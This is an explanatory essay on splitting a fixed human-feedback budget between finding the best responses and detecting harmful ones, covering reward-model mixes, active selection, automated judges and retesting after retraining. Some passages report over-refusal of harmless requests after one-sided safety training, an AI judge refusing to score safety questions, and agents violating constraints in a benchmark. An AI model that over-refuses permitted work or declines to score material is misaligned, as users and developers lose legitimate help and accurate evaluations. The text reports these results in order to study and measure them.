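A developer uses one budget to pay for both ratings that help find better responses and ratings that help find harmful ones. A simple model with invented costs illustrates how that budget might be divided, though real budgets are more complicated.

Suppose n₁ ratings go to finding the best response and n₂ go to sorting responses into acceptable and harmful, with n₁ + n₂ = n. The chance of a mistake on each task falls exponentially, at a rate set by the complexities H₁ and H₂, which are the sums of inverse squared gaps from the earlier sections. If naming the wrong best response costs A and a sorting mistake costs B, the expected loss is

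A·e^(−n₁/H₁) + B·e^(−n₂/H₂).

At the best split, the last rating spent on each task reduces the loss by the same amount:

(A/H₁)·e^(−n₁/H₁) = (B/H₂)·e^(−n₂/H₂).

Taking logarithms and replacing n₂ with n − n₁ gives

n₁ = n·H₁/(H₁ + H₂) + [H₁H₂/(H₁ + H₂)]·log(A·H₂ / (B·H₁)).

If the result is below zero or above n, one task gets the whole budget.

In the painkiller example, H₁ is 215, H₂ is 824 and n is 10,000. If both mistakes are equally bad, finding the best response gets 23% of the ratings. If a sorting mistake is a hundred times as bad, finding the best response still gets 15%. The split depends mostly on difficulty, because how bad each mistake is enters the formula only through a logarithm. Each tenfold increase in B moves about 390 ratings to sorting, whatever the size of the budget. A sorting mistake would have to be about 700,000 times as bad for sorting to get all 10,000 ratings.

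With a small budget, 390 ratings is a lot. If the developer has only 1,000 ratings, 44% of them go to finding the best response when both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and none do when sorting mistakes are a hundred times worse.

Misjudging how serious each kind of mistake is does less damage than ignoring difficulty. If sorting mistakes are a hundred times as serious as best-response mistakes, but the developer uses the split for equally serious mistakes, the expected loss is about twice the minimum. If the developer instead divides the ratings evenly, the loss is about 55 times the minimum. The split is also sensitive to small changes in the responses. Moving types C and D from 0.05 to 0.04 away from the threshold lowers the best-response share from 23% to 18%, a bigger shift than a tenfold change in the relative seriousness of the mistakes would cause.

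The model exaggerates the conflict by assuming that each rating serves only one task. In the example, the ratings used for sorting would nearly always identify the best type as well. Huang and colleagues likewise use every test result for both of ProEval's tasks.

### When errors fall slowly

Exponential error is a feature of problems with a short list of clearly separated options. The error in an estimated rate falls only as one over the square root of the number of ratings. So does the value lost by recommending the wrong response, if there are many responses of nearly equal quality. With both tasks in this form, the loss is

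A·c₁/√n₁ + B·c₂/√n₂,

where c₁ and c₂ measure how noisy each task is. Equating the marginal gains as before gives

n₂/n₁ = (B·c₂ / (A·c₁))^(2/3).

The costs are no longer inside a logarithm. If the two tasks are equally noisy and equally important, each gets half of the budget. Making B a hundred times larger multiplies the ratio of the shares by about 21.5, which leaves only 4% for the best response. (If the loss depends on the squared error, the power is one half and the ratio is 10.)

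The difference comes from how quickly extra ratings reduce the error. When error falls exponentially, about 1,900 more ratings make a sorting mistake ten times less likely, so even a very serious mistake soon becomes too rare to justify more ratings. When error falls with the square root of the number of ratings, reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many ratings. The error never becomes negligible within a realistic budget, so the more serious its consequences, the more of the budget goes to reducing it.

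The right split therefore depends on which of the four meanings of "mapping the worst" the developer intends. The table pairs each meaning with finding the best response, whose error remains exponential.

| What the other ratings are for | Error after n ratings | Best-response share, equal costs | Best-response share, harm task 100 times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the worst type | e^(−n/25) | 89% | 88% |
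| Sorting all types at 0.5 | e^(−n/824) | 23% | 15% |
| Estimating how often responses are unacceptable | 0.196/√n | 22% | 13% |
| Finding a kind of failure that occurs once in 10,000 responses | e^(−n/10,000) | 10% | 0.5% |

Type E is so much worse than the others that identifying it as the worst takes very few ratings. When the goal is to estimate a rate instead, the error falls slowly as ratings are added. The error on the best response still falls exponentially, however, so the division of the budget depends only logarithmically on the relative importance of the two errors. It would depend on that importance raised to the power of two-thirds only if both errors fell slowly.

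Random sampling is an unreliable way to find a rare kind of failure. Even with 90% of the budget spent on the search, there is a 41% chance that the failure never appears. Using the whole budget would reduce that only to 37%. A developer needs a better search, such as targeted red-teaming, more than a larger share of the ratings. If targeting made the failure ten times as common among the responses tested, a search with the same 90% of the budget would miss it about once in 8,000 attempts.

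### Does training need both kinds of example?

In the model, a rating only provides information. In training, an example also changes the system's behavior, so a one-sided budget can do active harm.

Bai and colleagues tested this in 2022 by training reward models on 42,000 comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, varying the harmlessness share from 0 to 100% in steps of 10%. A reward model trained on only one kind scored well below chance on the other, because the two kinds often reward opposite behaviour. A model that has learned only to prefer the more obliging answer will pick the harmful one when the request is harmful.

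Larger reward models were less sensitive to the mix. Their combined accuracy dropped sharply when nearly all the data was of one kind, but otherwise changed little with the proportions. A second experiment kept the data fixed and raised the weight on harmlessness from 1 to 10. This lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model (13 million parameters) and by 1.5% in the largest (52 billion).

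In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) find the same need for both kinds in much smaller datasets. Their training set had 2,400 examples, half of them harmful prompts with safe responses and half harmless prompts that look harmful. They chose the harmful half using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often name, such as "biological weapons". They kept the features that were more common in safety data than in ordinary data, then repeatedly picked the prompt that added the most new features per word. For the harmless half, one AI model rewrote harmless prompts until a safety classifier wrongly flagged them, while another checked that they were still harmless.

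The table shows a Llama model's average results on several tests after training on different datasets. WildJailbreak and TRIDENT-Edge are existing public datasets. Of the two, only WildJailbreak includes harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

| Training data | Examples | Unsafe responses to harmful prompts | Harmless prompts declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halves | 2,400 | 4.4% | 27.7% |
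| Harmful prompts only | 2,400 | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Harmless lookalikes only | 2,400 | 27.4% | 18.1% |
| WildJailbreak | 262,000 | 10.8% | 28.5% |
| TRIDENT-Edge | 19,000 | 2.0% | 49.2% |

The small mixed set beat WildJailbreak on both measures with less than a hundredth as many examples. Compared with TRIDENT-Edge, it led to about 21 fewer over-refusals per 100 harmless prompts but 2.4 more unsafe responses per 100 harmful ones. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, that is a good trade only if an unsafe response is less than about nine times as bad as an over-refusal. Li and colleagues rank the datasets by a score that weights the two errors equally, but many developers would weight them differently.

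The method used to select the prompts seems to help too. With 1,200 harmful prompts from one pool, it gave an average unsafe rate of 8.9%, compared with 13.1% for random selection. The comparison measured only unsafe responses, so it does not show whether better coverage also increased over-refusal.

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) measured both in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*. They sampled 64 responses to each of 5,000 harmful prompts and ranked the prompts by how often the model's response was harmful. They then trained the model on the hardest half of the usable prompts, paired with its own safe responses. These are the results for Llama 3 8B on one collection of attacks and harmless lookalikes.

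| Training data | Attack success rate | Harmless lookalikes declined |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.5% | 22.4% |
| Hardest harmful prompts only | 2.1% | 83.8% |
| Hardest harmful prompts plus as many lookalikes | 5.1% | 49.0% |
| Random harmful prompts plus as many lookalikes | 7.9% | 30.0% |

Adding lookalikes undid much of the damage from the one-sided set. When the hardest prompts were then chosen instead of random ones, the model stopped 2.8 more attacks per 100 but also declined 19 more harmless requests per 100. This traded one kind of error for the other and did not clearly improve the model. With equal numbers of attacks and harmless requests, hard prompts are worth choosing only if a missed refusal is at least seven times as bad as an over-refusal.

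"Data-efficient" here refers to the number of training examples, which can be very different from the amount of feedback. Gupta and colleagues needed 320,000 responses, each judged by three classifiers, to find about 1,200 hard prompts. Li and colleagues selected their examples from much larger collections that others had built. Methods like these save training time, but they reduce the number of human ratings needed only if automated judges are good enough to select the examples.

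### Is there a best proportion?

In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) varied the amount of general-purpose data mixed with a fixed set of safety examples when training a small Brazilian Portuguese model. As the share of general-purpose data rose from 10% to 50%, over-refusal fell from 32.4% to 5.9%, then rose to 11.8% at 60%. Refusal of harmful prompts stayed at 100% until the general-purpose share reached 30% and was between 87.5% and 93.8% after that. They recommend about 40% general-purpose data.

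That figure is weak evidence for how other projects should divide their budgets. Menezes and colleagues trained only one model at each setting and scored its safety on 16 prompts, so the drop from 100% to 87.5% is a difference of two prompts. Other studies find different relationships between the data mix and safety. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) mixed 4,000 safety examples with 4,000 to 20,000 general ones and found that more general data protected the model's other abilities but reduced the gain in safety. *DataRx* (2026) reports that a few good safety examples sharply reduced attack success on one dataset, but adding more sometimes raised it again, possibly because the examples covered too few kinds of risk. On another, noisier dataset, more safety data made the model less safe.

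A sensible starting point is equal numbers of harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes, plus enough general data to preserve the model's other abilities. The developer should then adjust the proportions based on the measured errors, dropping the equal split if a test on matched pairs shows that one error rate is already low, or if one error matters much more than the other. If a large model's results barely change across a wide range of mixes, as they did in 2022, there is little reason to use ratings to tune the proportions.

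### Should a developer choose which comparisons to collect?

Bandit theory suggests that a learner should pick its comparisons carefully. Liu and colleagues describe choosing comparisons and raters as an experimental design problem, where each new comparison should add as much information as possible. They note that many selection formulas rely on approximations whose quality in deep networks nobody has fully studied. Experimental results are mixed.

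In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of choosing which two responses a judge should see. For each prompt, they generated responses from 30 open-weight models and predicted each response's quality, along with the uncertainty of that prediction. Some selection methods came from bandit theory and were designed to keep regret low. Two new methods, DRTS and DeltaUCB, instead paired a response that might be very good with one that might be very bad. The table shows how much each method improved a model's average score on four general tests and a reward model's score on RewardBench 2, where scores run from 0 to 1.

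| Selection method | Gain for the trained model | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Low regret (two methods) | 0.016 and 0.023 | 0.230 and 0.224 |
| Greatest uncertainty | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Large predicted gap (DRTS and DeltaUCB) | 0.127 and 0.120 | 0.312 and 0.339 |

The low-regret methods found good responses, as theory predicts. But they kept comparing good responses with each other, which produced worse training data than random pairs. This is direct evidence that searching for the best response can be a poor way to use feedback, even if the developer cares only about helpfulness. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons with large predicted gaps between the responses produced a better model than training on 60,000 random ones. The reward model needed about 40,000 comparisons to match one trained on the full original dataset, so the savings depend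 on what the developer wants to train.

None of the four general tests measures harmfulness, and the judge scored responses for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions. Pairing the best response with the worst also reveals little about severity, so a developer would still need to compare bad responses with each other.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) reached a much less encouraging result. Their method picked the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest predicted gap. They tested it on helpfulness, harmlessness and general instructions, using four models with up to 7 billion parameters. It gave no consistent improvement over random pairs and took about 20 times as long per training cycle. The extra time would be easier to justify if labels were more expensive, but the method would still need to outperform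 random selection.

The two studies probably reached different results because their candidate responses came from different sources. Melikidze and colleagues chose among responses from 30 models of very different quality, so large gaps between responses were easy to find. Oh and colleagues used only responses from the model in training, which tend to resemble one another. Active selection did help their weakest model. On the harmlessness task, random selection sometimes made that model's general abilities collapse, and active selection prevented this.

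Noise in human judgements may also cancel the advantage of active methods over random ones. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used error-free simulated preferences on control tasks for its main experiments. When it used preferences from many real people, no active method beat its random counterpart.

Random selection is therefore a reasonable default when all the candidates come from one model. If they come from many models, pairs with large predicted gaps are worth trying. In either case, a small trial could show that another method works better. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) offers a good design for such a trial. It trains reward models on equal numbers of labels, uses each model to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and repeats the training 50 times with different data. The cost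 of generating candidates also matters, and Pukdee and colleagues recommend sampling fewer responses per comparison when it exceeds the cost of labelling.

### One stage or several?

The formula for dividing the budget requires H₁ and H₂, which the developer doesn't know at the start and can't measure well with a pilot. Suppose the developer uses 1,000 of the 10,000 ratings for a pilot, with 200 for each type of painkiller answer. The standard error for type C is about 0.035, so its estimated distance from the threshold could easily be anywhere from 0.015 to 0.085. Type C's contribution to H₂ is the inverse square of that distance, so the estimated contribution could be anywhere from about 140 to 4,400. If the developer fixed the whole split after the pilot, it could be very far from the best split.

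The pilot would still show that A, B and E are far from the threshold and that C and D might be on either side of it, which is enough to plan the next batch. The developer can recalculate after each batch, using a tolerance for borderline types as APT does.

Menezes and colleagues had to work in stages for a similar reason. In one round, they added refusal examples without adding general data, and the model then declined every harmful prompt in a small test but also half of the legitimate ones. Two more rounds of adjustment reduced over-refusal to 11.8%. In a larger test, the final model declined 97.2% of 218 harmful prompts and 9.2% of 184 legitimate ones. If they had committed their whole budget to the first plan, the model would have refused far too much.

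They also found that the training statistics could be badly misleading. In one attempt to teach refusal through comparisons, the model learned to rank the refusal above the harmful response in nearly every training pair. But when it generated its own responses, it refused none of 16 new harmful prompts. Each stage should therefore end with a test of what the model writes.

Collecting feedback in several stages is a bad choice if each stage is slow or expensive to set up, as might be the case with a panel of specialists who meet once. A developer can also skip the pilot if data from an earlier model already show which types are close to the threshold.

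### People or automated raters?

Automated judges are cheap but make mistakes. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out how to combine them with people when the aim is to estimate an average, such as the share of unacceptable responses. The automated judge rates every response, and a person also rates a random fraction π of them. The estimate corrects the automated average by the errors that the human ratings reveal, so it is right on average even if the judge is biased. The best fraction is

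π = √[(c_judge / c_human) · E / (V − E)],

where c_judge and c_human are the costs of one rating, E is the average squared difference between the judge and the person, and V is the variance of the human ratings. If E is nearly as large as V or larger, the developer should use only people.

Suppose raters reject half of all responses (V = 0.25), the automated judge is wrong 10% of the time (E = 0.10), and an automated rating costs a hundredth as much as a human one. People should then rate about 8% of the responses. The variance of the estimate is then about half what human ratings alone would give for the same money.

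The result is very different for rare harms. If 1% of responses are harmful, V is only about 0.0099. A judge with 99% accuracy has an E of 0.01, so under the formula it isn't worth using, because its errors are as common as the harm.

The judge becomes useful again if the developer knows where its errors are. Angelopoulos and colleagues also derive a rule that sends responses to people more often when the judge is more likely to be wrong, and always sends them when its doubt exceeds a certain level. If all of the judge's errors fell among the 5% of responses it was unsure about, people could rate just those, and the estimate would be as precise as rating everything by hand, at about 6% of the cost. However, automated judges are often poor at estimating their own uncertainty, and at the start there are no human ratings to check those estimates against, which is another reason for a pilot.

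These formulas apply to averages. For labelling training data, *ACT as Human* (2025) suggests a simpler rule: measure the automated annotator's error rate, send that share of the data to people, and add a buffer. The rule relies on an AI critic to find the wrong labels, and the buffer covers any that the critic misses. On four of six datasets, a 10% buffer nearly closed the gap in final performance.

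Automated judges can also refuse to score answers, which matters for safety. Menezes and colleagues found that their AI judge refused to score any answer to two of six safety questions. The average omitted those questions without notice, as it had in all eight of the project's earlier reports. A judge is most likely to refuse on the most disturbing material, so a developer should count its refusals and have people score those cases.

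### Where should the experts go?

Recognising severe harms often requires a specialist. A crowdworker, for example, may not know whether a set of laboratory instructions would work. Specialists are too expensive to read random responses, so an automated screen has to select what they read. Suppose one response in 10,000 is severely harmful, and the screen flags 90% of those and 0.1% of the rest. From a million responses, it would flag about 1,090, of which 90 would be severely harmful. A random sample of 1,090 would probably contain none.

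The screen would still miss ten severe responses, and reading unflagged responses at random would almost never find them. To measure what the screen misses, the developer can plant known severe responses among those it checks. If the screen misses a whole kind of harm, experts should spend more time writing attacks of that kind and examples for a better screen, and less time reading flagged responses. Expert labels would also be much less useful if specialists disagreed as often as ordinary raters do. The developer can check for this early by having two experts rate some of the same responses.

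### How much should go to retesting?

Retraining can undo safety gains even when the developer isn't trying to change how the model handles harmful requests. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested versions of OLMo 3, an open model, from different stages of its training. On one collection of harmful prompts, the original version gave unsafe answers 35.4% of the time. For the main assistant version, the rate fell to 4.8% after training on example answers, then rose to 9.8% after further training on comparisons and by reinforcement learning. Testing the model only after the example answers would therefore have underestimated its final rate of unsafe answers by about half.

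A setting can affect safety as much as training. Latif and colleagues also tested four sizes of Qwen3, which can either answer at once or write out its reasoning before answering. Turning reasoning on raised the unsafe rate at every size, by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points, so each setting that users can choose needs its own test.

Commercial releases show the same pattern. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested nine pairs of older and newer models on the same 40 scenarios. The newer model had a lower violation rate in five pairs and a higher one in four. For xAI's Grok, the rate rose from 40.0% to 62.8%. With only 40 scenarios, most of the other changes could be due to chance.

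*RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on two sets of prompts, one that stays the same and one that is new. The fixed set makes versions comparable, and the new one guards against a model that has merely learned the old test. The paper also proposes a simple measure of change between versions,

D = P(the new version's type of outcome differs from the old version's),

where the outcomes are choices such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. Suppose two versions each decline 100 of 1,000 prompts, but only 40 of those prompts are the same. The refusal rate hasn't moved, yet D is 12%, and it points to 120 prompts that somebody should look at. The measure is cheap because it needs no new human ratings until something changes. It can't detect a change in the content of an answer, so a dangerous dose that replaces a safe one would leave D at zero.

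A test that only measures refusals has the same weakness. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a version of GPT-4o mini still declined most harmful requests after further training on ordinary instructions, but some of the answers it gave were threatening or abusive, unlike the original model's. The paper also found that models trained in nearly the same way could differ in measured harmfulness because of chance in the training process. A result from one training run may therefore not hold for the next, even with the same data and settings.

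Fixing a problem after a retest may take little data. Latif and colleagues used only 30 training prompts to reduce unsafe output from a small reasoning model. But their method tests 30 slightly altered copies of the model at each step, so an AI judge has to score 900 responses per step if every copy answers every prompt. The same judge scored the final test, so part of the improvement could come from the model learning that judge's preferences.

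Retesting can take up a large part of a fixed budget. A tester needs about 580 independent prompts per version to show, at two standard errors, that a harm rate has risen from 2% to 4%. Testing ten retrained versions would take 5,800 ratings, more than half of the 10,000 in the example. A developer who expects to retrain often should set those ratings aside before dividing the rest between the best response and the harmful ones. The reserve can shrink if automated judges prove accurate on these prompts, or if several updates in a row produce almost no change on either set. It should grow if the developer starts training on a new kind of data or gives the model new abilities, because old prompts are then least likely to reveal what has changed.
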